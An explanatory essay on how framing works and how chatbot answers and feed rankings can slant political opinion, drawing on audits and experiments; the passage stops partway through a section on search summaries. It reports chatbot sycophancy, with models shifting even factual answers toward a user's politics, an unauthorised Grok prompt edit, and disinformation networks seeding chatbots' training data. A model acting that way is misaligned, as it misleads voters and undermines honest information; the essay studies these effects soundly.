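# How chatbots and recommendation feeds shape collective beliefs through framing

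## What framing is and how its effects are measured

Framing means presenting an issue in a way that makes some considerations stand out over others. For example, a television news story can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a test of free speech and emphasize the marchers' right to speak, or present it as a threat to public order and emphasize the risk of violence. Both stories can be entirely accurate. For *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed participants one of two such local news stories. Those who watched the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan than those who watched the public order story.

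Research on framing developed around journalists, politicians and campaigners. Recommendation feeds (the ranked streams of posts that social media platforms assemble for each user) and chatbots (which write answers on request) now play a similar role in how many people get their news. Whether they shape what a population believes depends on three claims: that a system's output is slanted, that slanted output changes the views of the people who read it, and that it changes public opinion. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a slanted answer may not persuade its readers, and a persuasive one may reach too few people to affect public opinion.

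### Equivalence and emphasis

Scholars have not agreed on one definition of "frame". Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, compares seven published definitions and finds that they describe two different things. Some writers mean the words, images and style that a speaker uses, which Druckman calls a frame in communication. Others mean what a person considers relevant when thinking about a situation, which he calls a frame in thought. A framing effect occurs when a frame in communication changes a frame in thought and, usually, the opinion based on it.

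Equivalence framing states logically identical information in different words, such as 95% employment or 5% unemployment, and 97% fat-free or 3% fat. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the standard demonstration, known as the disease problem. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia read that an unusual disease threatened to kill 600 Americans and that the country had to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The version given to another group of 155 described the same outcomes as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance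 that all 600 would.

Saving 200 of 600 people means losing the other 400, so both groups faced the same choice. Yet 72% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and only 22% chose it when they were described as lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

They explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so readers count rescues as gains. Saving 200 lives feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the certain rescue look better than a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The word "die" sets the reference point at no deaths, so readers count deaths as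 losses. Because 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, the certain loss looks worse than a two-in-three chance that all 600 will die.

Questions that seem equivalent can differ in meaning. Americans have been more willing to support government help for "poor people" than for "people on welfare", and some scholars cite this as an example of identical questions getting different answers. Druckman objects that many poor people are not on welfare, so the two questions may be about different groups. A clearer example of equivalent wordings comes from the mid-1970s, when 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech but only about 22% would "forbid" it.

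Emphasis framing stresses some relevant considerations over others without stating anything false. The two Klan stories are an example, as are two arguments about spending on the poor, one stressing the chance to get ahead and the other stressing higher taxes. The order of material can also create emphasis. In a survey experiment from the early Cold War, 36% of respondents agreed that the United States should admit reporters from Communist newspapers. The figure was 73% among respondents who had first answered a question about whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. The earlier question brought to mind fairness, a different consideration from hostility to Communism, so Druckman places the result nearer to emphasis than to equivalence, even though the wording of the question about Communist reporters did not change.

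The distinction affects how harshly one judges the audience. Someone who prefers a programme when it is described as saving 200 people but rejects it when it is described as letting 400 die has contradictory preferences that no government could satisfy, whereas someone who comes to oppose a rally because the danger now seems to outweigh the principle is not being inconsistent. The worry with emphasis framing is instead that whoever chooses the emphasis can steer the conclusion. Most political argument uses emphasis framing, and so would most of what a feed or chatbot could do to a contested issue.

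### Agenda-setting, priming and new information

News can also change opinion through agenda-setting and priming, which are closely related to framing. *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing* (Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke, 2016) defines agenda-setting as the process by which more coverage of an issue leads people to see it as more important. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) trace this research to a 1972 study by McCombs and Shaw. In priming, people use an idea that has become salient as the standard for judging something else.

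Suppose a city's news outlets run stories about crime for a month. Agenda-setting occurs if more residents then name crime as the city's main problem. Priming occurs if residents start to judge the mayor by the crime rate when they used to judge by the schools. The stories frame crime if they present it as, for example, a failure of policing when they could have presented it as a result of poverty. Persuasion by new information occurs if a story reports that burglaries have doubled, and readers who did not know this change their minds about hiring more police.

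In practice, research separates these categories less clearly. *The End of Framing as We Know It* (Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, 2016) argues that "framing" has come to overlap with priming, agenda-setting and persuasion, so that the term covers a wide range of media effects and explains very little. This overlap appears even in careful work. For example, if a candidate talks mostly about the economy and voters then judge the candidates on economic policy, Druckman counts this as emphasis framing, but it fits the definition of priming just as well.

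### Weights and evaluations

Some simple arithmetic helps to keep emphasis apart from information. Treat a person's attitude as a weighted sum of the considerations that the person brings to the matter:

attitude = Σ (*w* × *v*)

Here *v* is how a consideration counts for or against the thing in question, *w* is the weight the person gives that consideration, and the weights add up to 1.

For example, a resident might be deciding whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. They rate the rally +2 on free speech and −3 on public safety. With equal weights, their attitude is (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −3) = −0.5, so they mildly oppose the rally. They then read an article that dwells on free speech, which shifts the weights to 0.7 for speech and 0.3 for safety. Their attitude becomes (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × −3) = +0.5, so they mildly support the rally, even though neither rating has changed. With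 these ratings, the resident supports the rally when the weight on speech is above 0.6, so a small change of emphasis can switch the position of someone who starts near that weight. Someone who rates the rally −10 on safety and still +2 on speech would need a weight above 0.83 on speech to support it.

New information can change how a person rates a consideration. If the police publish a convincing plan to keep the crowds apart, the resident may revise public safety from −3 to −1. At equal weights the attitude is then (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) = +0.5, which matches the earlier result from changing the weights. Information can also add a consideration. If the resident still rates public safety at −3 but learns that a ban would probably cost the city an expensive lawsuit, and rates that at +2, three equal weights give an attitude of about +0.33.

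Both routes can end at +0.5, so researchers can't tell from a final opinion which one a person took. They also have to measure the weights and beliefs. Nelson and colleagues did this in their Klan experiments and found that the frames changed how important public order seemed to people, which is the change in *w* that the model describes. The weights can also change while the opinion stays the same. In work by Kinder and Sanders that Druckman reviews, white Americans opposed affirmative action whether it was described as an undeserved advantage or as reverse discrimination, so a poll that asked only "for or against" would have recorded no effect. But their opposition rested largely on racial attitudes under the first description and on a sense of threat to their own interests under the second.

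The model treats weights and evaluations as if they changed separately, but real messages seldom change only one. For example, a story about public order will usually mention some past violence, which is new information to viewers who had not heard of it. Researchers still dispute how much of a typical "emphasis" effect comes from such information.

Researchers disagree about how a frame changes the weight people give to different considerations. One explanation is accessibility, meaning that a consideration people have heard often or recently comes to mind first, and they use it without noticing. The most commonly cited evidence comes from experiments with word lists. Higgins, Rholes and Jones had people memorise words such as "adventurous" or "reckless" in what looked like an unrelated task, and the words influenced how they later judged an ambiguous stranger. Druckman points out that nobody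 in such an experiment hears a speaker make a case about an issue, so it is weak evidence about political frames. When Nelson, Oxley and their collaborators tested accessibility directly, they found no sign of it. Their participants seemed to think consciously about which consideration mattered more. If so, people can also examine a frame and reject it.

### How experiments measure an effect

A survey may find that viewers of the free speech story are more tolerant than other people. This is weak evidence that the story made them more tolerant, because tolerant people may have chosen that channel. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to see different versions of the story. The groups then differ on average only in what they saw, so any later gap in opinion larger than chance would produce is an effect of the version.

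The size of a measured framing effect also depends on what researchers compare. Many framing experiments, including the disease problem, compare one frame with another. The gap of 50 percentage points in the disease problem therefore cannot show how far either wording moved people from the view they would otherwise have held. Measuring that requires a control group, which sees no frame or a neutral text. Suppose 45% of a control group would allow the rally, compared with 55% of those who read the free speech story and 40% of those who read the public order story. The frames are 15 points apart, but the free speech story raised support by 10 points and the public order story lowered it by 5. Comparing two frames will tend to produce a larger figure than comparing one frame with a control group, even when the stories are equally persuasive.

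Percentage points suit yes-or-no questions. For opinions on a scale, researchers often divide the shift in the average by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much opinions vary. If answers on a seven-point scale have an SD of 1.5 and a message moves the average by 0.3 points, the effect is 0.2 SD. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile. Expressing effects in SD lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but it hides what the original question was.

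The intent-to-treat effect, an important measure in studies outside the laboratory, is the average effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not the person saw the message. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to receive a set of posts, 600 of them open the app, and the posts shift those 600 people's views by an average of 5 points. The average effect across all 1,000 is 3 points. Excluding the 400 who never opened the app would lose the protection of random assignment, because people who open an app differ from those who don't. The intent-to-treat effect is also closer to what a policy maker needs to know, because people ignore messages in ordinary life too.

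### How large the effects are

The disease problem is a poor guide to typical framing effects. Its wording, probabilities and amounts produce one of the strongest framing effects on record, according to the reviews that Druckman cites. The effect also tends to disappear when people have to give a reason for their choice, and it shrinks among those who hold strong attitudes. One group of researchers reproduced it when they called the task a "medical research" problem but found no effect when they called it a "statistical research" problem.

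In Druckman's own experiment, party labels removed much of the effect. He asked students which party they identified with, and about three weeks later gave them the disease problem. Some saw the options with the usual labels, "Program A" and "Program B", while others saw the same options labelled as the Democrats' programme and the Republicans' programme. The table gives the share who chose the certain option.

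| Who backs the certain option | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No party named | 68% | 24% | 44 points |
| The student's own party | 74% | 59% | 15 points |
| The opposing party | 29% | 18% | 11 points |

Each percentage is based on 50 to 65 students, so the margin of error is as large as 14 points. The difference between gaps of 15 and 11 points is therefore too small to interpret, but the fall from 44 is not. The columns show that party positions influenced students instead. With the "saved" wording, switching which option the student's own party backed changed the result by 45 points, about as much as the frame had when no party was named. Students who knew where their party stood mostly followed it. Following the party may be sensible, since a party label is informative, or it may expose students to another kind of steering.

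The broadest evidence on political framing comes from *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 138 experiments. Across contexts, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but the effects were small in more realistic experiments, where people met competing frames. Effects on behaviour were negligible. These labels usually follow the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, which treats 0.2 standard deviations as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

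The weighting model offers a simple explanation for why framing effects shrink when frames compete. If one article shifts a resident's weights towards free speech and the next shifts them towards safety, the weights may end up close to where they began. The result on behaviour matters as much, because people worry about opinion largely for its effect on voting, donating and protesting. A frame that changes an answer given minutes after reading may never change what people do. A typical experiment also has a captive audience, so its results are hard to generalise to people who could have scrolled past.

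### Who can frame successfully

Druckman lists five conditions that strengthen or weaken emphasis framing: people's existing predispositions, discussion with others, political knowledge, competition between frames, and the credibility of the source. He tested credibility in another set of experiments from 2001. An article on a Klan rally shifted opinion towards its frame when readers believed it came from the *New York Times*, but not when they believed it came from the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. This suggests that a speaker needs some credibility with the audience for emphasis framing to work.

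A source's standing can depend on the reader's politics. In two survey experiments on how a rally was framed, Hartman and Weber (2009), in *Who Said What?*, found that a frame influenced readers only when they shared the source's ideology. Regardless of the frame's content, committed liberals and conservatives alike would oppose a rally on grounds of public safety, or support it on grounds of free speech, if the argument came from their own side.

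Predispositions can even reverse a frame's effect. In an experiment that Druckman describes, Gross gave people a news article that blamed the 1992 Los Angeles riots on the individuals involved. Readers low in racial prejudice rejected that account and ended up with more liberal views on race and welfare than before, apparently because they had argued back as they read. *Framing Effects* describes a similar pattern in a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to frames and party cues by falling back on their existing party loyalties, whichever side the frame favoured. This reinforcement was strongest among voters with little political knowledge who sided with the party that "owned" the issue. Much of the earlier evidence for strong framing effects came from laboratory studies of topics that few people cared about, and an issue at the centre of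 a national campaign leaves far less room for such effects.

### Selecting messages and composing them

One way an AI system can frame an issue is by selecting among existing messages, as a feed does, without changing their wording. Suppose ten accurate posts about a rally are available, and a feed puts the four about violence at the top. The user then sees the rally framed as a matter of public order, though none of the ten writers intended that frame. Similarly, in the survey about Communist reporters, question order alone changed which consideration people had in mind.

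When someone asks a chatbot whether the city should permit the rally, the chatbot writes a new message. It mentions some considerations and omits others, puts one first, and chooses the words for each. It can therefore frame by equivalence as well as by emphasis, for instance by describing a 10% risk of injury as a 90% chance that nobody gets hurt.

Feeds and chatbots also give readers different cues about the source. Posts in a feed usually show their authors' names and often hint at their politics, so readers can discount sources they distrust, as participants in the tabloid experiment did. A chatbot's answer has no human byline and normally no party label, so how strongly its framing affects readers may depend instead on how credible they find the chatbot itself.

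Researchers also have to test chatbots and feeds differently. For a chatbot, they can assign each participant an answer to read, much as Nelson and colleagues assigned news stories, and compare its effect with that of a neutral answer. For a feed, they usually assign a way of ranking posts and let people scroll. What each participant sees then varies, so the natural measure is the effect of being assigned that ranking, known as an intent-to-treat effect. An effect of 0.1 SD from reading one slanted answer is therefore not equivalent to an effect of 0.1 SD from weeks with a different feed.

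## How a frame gets into a chatbot's answer

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot, "Should my state give driving licences to illegal immigrants?" The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developer trained the model on a large amount of text and then adjusted it to produce the kind of answer that people rate highly. The software puts the operator's hidden instructions before the voter's question, often with notes on the voter's earlier conversations, and may add web pages from a live search. The answer could open with road safety or with border enforcement, and the voter could not tell which of these influences determined the order.

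Latent framing is a slant in a model's default answers that no user asked for. Prompted framing is a slant that someone produces by instructing the model to take a perspective. The voter's phrase "illegal immigrants" falls somewhere between the two, since it is not an instruction but can work like a mild one.

Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers send a system many questions and score the answers. Audits can show that the answers are slanted, but not whether the slant influenced anyone, because they don't measure readers' opinions.

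### Training text

A model learns from its training text which words and arguments tend to go together. Writers who say "illegal immigrants" probably argue for enforcement more often than writers who say "undocumented migrants", so a model trained on both can learn the political views that go with each term. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) suggests this as one reason why a user's vocabulary affects the answer, though its experiment could not test the cause.

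The supply of text also matters, because where a subject has little independent coverage, one determined publisher can provide much of what exists. Lawfare describes state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. According to the ratings company NewsGuard, cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), a Moscow-based network called Pravda aims to influence chatbots' results more than human readers. False claims are misinformation rather than emphasis framing, but accurate, one-sided text could get into the models the same way.

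Researchers can study what a model has learned by questioning it without web search or background material. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues did this in February and March 2026, as described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). They asked several leading models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, the questionnaires that match voters with politicians, and mapped the statements along two political dimensions.

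Audits of this kind have mostly found a left lean. Shimabukuro (2026) lists several, including PoliticsBench, which put eight major models through role-played political conversations. Seven leaned left, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, leaned right. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports on a *Washington Post* test from June 2026 in which ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments and Gemini presented arguments from both sides. These results can't be attributed to training text alone, because the models had also been through the next stage.

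### Post-training

In post-training, people compare a model's answers, or another model grades them against written principles, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Frames can enter through the raters' preferences or the principles. Anthropic, for instance, has trained its model Claude to avoid implying that one ideology is superior, according to Fortune (2025). Even a rule to use neutral terms requires someone to decide which terms are neutral, and for the driving licence question, neither "illegal" nor "undocumented" would satisfy everyone.

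If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training on their ratings rewards agreement. This is one explanation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences can make models more likely to give the answer a user favours. They also cite a finding that training models to follow instructions increased sycophancy on political questions when the prompt gave the user's ideology.

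Sycophancy also occurs outside politics. Stanford researchers tested 11 leading models on roughly 12,000 social prompts and found that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, according to Particle.news' *Stanford Study Finds Chatbots Over-Affirm Users, Shaping Worse Decisions*. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time when human readers had decided against them.

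To separate the effect of post-training from that of the training text, researchers would need to test versions of the same model from each stage of training. Outsiders can do this for some open models, but companies rarely release the intermediate versions of their commercial ones. For the chatbots that most people use, outsiders therefore mostly have to infer where a latent slant came from.

### The operator's instructions

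Operators place hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before each conversation. Fortune reports that Anthropic uses its system prompt to instruct Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model, and the change then affects every conversation.

In the best-known case, on 14 May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began answering unrelated posts, including one about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised tighter review and began to publish Grok's system prompts.

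People noticed the remarks because they were off topic. If a chatbot were instructed to mention crime first whenever a user asks about immigration, each answer would look ordinary on its own. To detect the change, an auditor would have to ask the same questions before and after it was made.

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) used repeated questioning of this kind. The researchers combined 573 questions with 22 variations of the prompt to make 12,606 queries, which they sent to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They collected more than 16 million answers, according to *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025). The answers to some questions should not have depended on the news, so a change in those answers pointed to a change in the system.

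The team found gradual drifts and abrupt shifts, mostly mild but persistent across questions. Some coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation. The team also asked the models to compare candidates on various traits. The models most often linked Donald Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt", and frequently linked Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". But the models rated all the candidates about equally "weak", despite months of coverage of Joe Biden's age and health, so the researchers suspected a specific safeguard on that subject. Because they queried the models through programming interfaces, they could have missed a change to a consumer app's system prompt, like the one made to Grok's.

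### Sources from the web

A model's training ends well before polling day, so a chatbot has to search for anything current, and it must first choose what to look up. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races in the 18 days before the November 2026 midterms, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and mostly looked up positions. Two voters who ask the same question could therefore both receive accurate answers, one framing the race as a contest and the other as a choice between policies.

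The models also relied on different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites, while more than half of Claude's were to news. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day.

Partisans can write pages for these searches to find. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT was picking up sites posing as local news before the midterms, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes NPR's test. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published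 16 stories, all about McCann. ChatGPT cited the Beacon's wider network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. The sample was small, and NPR chose competitive races, where such sites were likely to exist.

A slant can also arise without anyone intending to mislead. Miyazaki and Hall found that five models from three companies all steered left-leaning Japanese voters towards the Communist Party, though Japan has other left-leaning parties. They traced this to the party's website, which was unusually open to AI systems while major news outlets were blocking them. When newspapers block AI systems, sites that stay open may gain more influence over chatbots' answers.

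Retrieval is easier to inspect than training because many chatbots list their citations, but it is still hard to score. In a study by the company Forum AI, four chatbots' election answers failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three faults, so it doesn't measure how common bias was.

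### The user's own words

In the most detailed test of how a user's wording affects a model's answers, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues studied what they call ideological mimicry, a shift in a model's stated position towards the politics that a user's message conveys. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics, such as abortion, climate policy and the war in Gaza, using questions suited to the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

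In one treatment the researchers changed only a contested term, so that a question mentioned "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. In another they changed the premise. A question about immigration might mention pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth before asking about policy. The ten models either chose from five options or wrote freely, and three of them also scored the free text. The researchers placed every answer on a five-point scale, with higher numbers for the side they had labelled "pro".

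On a scale four points long, changing the term moved the average answer by 0.74 points, a little under a fifth of the scale. Changing the premise moved it by 1.14 points, a little over a quarter.

Such a shift changes the side a model takes only if it crosses the midpoint. An answer that moves from 3.4 to 2.6 goes from support to opposition, while one that moves from 4.8 to 4.0 shifts just as far but still supports the policy. The table gives the share of matched questions on which a change of term alone reversed the model's side. Anyone can download open-weight models, while closed models are available only through their developers' services.

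| Models | Multiple choice | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Almost all the closed models' multiple-choice reversals came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which had a reversal rate of 20.9%. The rates for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were at most 0.9%. Reversals were rarer in free-text answers, which are closer to ordinary use, though the rate for open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored the answers. In typical use, a contested term seems more likely to tilt a commercial chatbot's answer than to reverse it.

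The premise results call for more caution. In the multiple-choice version, the models rated their agreement with separate statements from each side. A model that mildly agreed with everything would score 4 on a "pro" statement and, once the researchers had reversed the scale, 2 on an "anti" statement, which is a two-point gap without any change of political position. In free text, some of the movement may come from the models answering the question asked, since a person who asks about pressure on public services presumably wants to hear about public services.

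Other experiments suggest that the problem extends to matters of fact. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) collected 14,400 answers from six models after telling them what the user believed. These beliefs ranged from views on abortion to the claim that gravity does not make objects fall. The models adapted to the user's framing even on factual topics. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on cases from law, medicine, finance and robotics. They found that a model could answer individual questions accurately yet fail when the same question was reworded.

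### What the chatbot knows about the user

A chatbot can also adapt its answers to who the user seems to be. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues attached short biographies to neutral questions, a stated ideology made the largest difference. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model, while race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. Cen and colleagues found that all the models they tested were sensitive to statements such as "I am a Democrat". Gemini models were the most sensitive and GPT models the least.

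Few people introduce themselves that way. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested more natural conversations. They had a language model play five kinds of user, from a populist right-winger to an anti-establishment progressive, without stating an ideology outright. Each character argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines in three tones, 100 times per combination. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

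After each conversation, the researchers asked the same factual questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" in about 60–70% of responses to the most conservative character, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals. In the remaining responses, it often acknowledged "concerns" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said "no" almost every time, whoever was asking. It therefore seems to adapt its answers more when a question leaves more room for hedging.

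Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound because the simulated users were told to persuade the chatbot and expressed their politics more clearly than most people do. Real users' views are harder to infer. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research in which people said that models had understood their political views accurately only about half the time.

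A field audit at Princeton indicates how much smaller the effect may be in practice. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races asked their own ChatGPT accounts election questions in the last days before the midterms. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so answers would differ somewhat even if memory had no effect. Two AI judges, who weren't told which setting had produced each answer, rated it from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans).

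Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. This standard deviation measures variation between answers, so the figure is not comparable with a shift in anyone's opinion. Some individual differences were much larger: a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 with memory off and −3 with it on. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an endorsement. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone and concluded, in a preliminary analysis, that the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

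### How developers test for even-handedness

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with the prompts on each topic written from five political perspectives. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI says GPT-5 cuts political bias by 30% in internal tests*, a language model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's charged language, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on bias than its predecessors. Emotionally charged prompts produced the most bias, especially strongly liberal ones.

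OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's live responses showed signs of political bias, MediaPost reports. This can be reconciled with the Princeton result, partly because the estimate covers all responses, including recipes and code. OpenAI's grader also checks each answer on its own for faults, whereas the Princeton team compared several answers to the same question. An answer that begins with one candidate's record on drug prices may look fair to someone who hasn't seen the version another voter received.

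Anthropic's Paired Prompts method sends a model requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and checks whether the model treats both the same way. For the driving licence question, one prompt might ask for an essay in favour and the other for an essay against. In November 2025, an automated version rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Those models have since been superseded. A Claude model did the grading, but it rated two competitors above Anthropic's own model, so it was at least not grossly biased.

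The results still depend on the grader. When Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the judge, the results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this to the graders' different standards of fairness. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias, so a better grader would not settle whether an answer is biased. Two possible standards, equal treatment of both sides and agreement with expert evidence, conflict whenever the evidence favours one side. For example, a chatbot that gave equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism would treat both sides equally but would not reflect the expert evidence.

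A third standard is perceived fairness, which depends on who is judging. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans to assess 24 models' answers to 30 political prompts. According to Shimabukuro's summary, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. These ratings measure public perception, but readers who are mistaken about the facts may see an accurate answer as slanted. A developer that trained its model to satisfy these readers could produce answers that voters in both parties consider fair but specialists consider wrong.

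## What framed chatbot answers do to readers' opinions

Audits don't show whether a slanted answer changes readers' opinions, so researchers have turned to randomised experiments. The main difficulty is keeping the facts constant. A model that writes a liberal and a conservative account of the same event will probably use different facts as well as different words, and readers may respond to either.

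### Accurate summaries of two historical events

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether accurate summaries of history could change people's views on present-day issues. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students campaigned for courses on the histories of people of colour.

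One group read text from Wikipedia. The other three groups read summaries by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a list of political survey questions with liberal or conservative answers, so that it would write from that perspective. After each summary, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether teaching should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

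| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 SD |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 SD |

The default summaries moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones, even though nobody had asked for a slant in them. The effect was still small, at 0.14 SD, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 56th percentile. Shu and colleagues describe it as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but that overstates a change of a tenth of a point that happens to cross 3.5.

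The comparison also can't establish which text was slanted. Because every participant read something, the result would look the same if GPT-4o were neutral and Wikipedia had made its readers more conservative. The team's companion paper, *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), says that no source is unbiased, including Wikipedia. Some further evidence suggests that GPT-4o was slanted. When the researchers had it summarise many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, it tended to frame those in a liberal way too, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian. They did not test those summaries on readers.

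The default summaries had an effect overall, but no statistically significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. This is mostly because the groups are small. An effect of 0.14 SD is only just detectable in a comparison of about 950 people, and would usually go undetected with a third as many. The overall effect is also roughly an average of the effects in the three groups, so if it is real, it can hardly be zero in all of them. But a further test by Shu and colleagues, designed to weigh the evidence for no effect, moderately favoured no effect in each group. The result for default summaries therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

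The evidence that deliberate framing shifts opinions is firmer. Liberal-framed summaries moved all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. Conservative-framed summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives, who moved by 0.17 points. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with the model's own lean and produced less effective text. The liberal summaries' effect on conservatives is notable because frames from human sources have sometimes worked only on people who shared the source's ideology, though these summaries carried no party label.

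The experiment isolates framing only to the extent that the texts were otherwise similar. Karell and colleagues edited the Wikipedia articles to match the AI summaries in length and checked that every version contained the answers to the factual questions participants would later be asked. Beyond those facts, the versions could differ in what they included.

The AI texts also had shorter sentences and were easier to read, and their readers scored 0.48 SD higher on the factual questions. Some of the default effect may therefore come from readers absorbing more of a story about strikers or student protesters, whatever its slant. Comparing the liberal and conservative versions largely avoids this problem, since the same model wrote both. Their readers' opinions differed by 0.31 points, or roughly 0.4 SD, which is the combined effect of two opposed frames.

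Finally, everyone in a group read the same two texts, so the results depend on just eight texts from two sources. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release on the study, the team call the effects modest but suggest that they could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is possible, but participants read the summaries only once, and testing for a build-up would take an experiment lasting weeks or months.

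### Search summaries that add no facts to the page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) came closer to holding the facts constant. They built mock search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified foods. Each page listed 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. They then told GPT-4o to condense the results into a 100-word summary emphasising only the benefits or only the harms.

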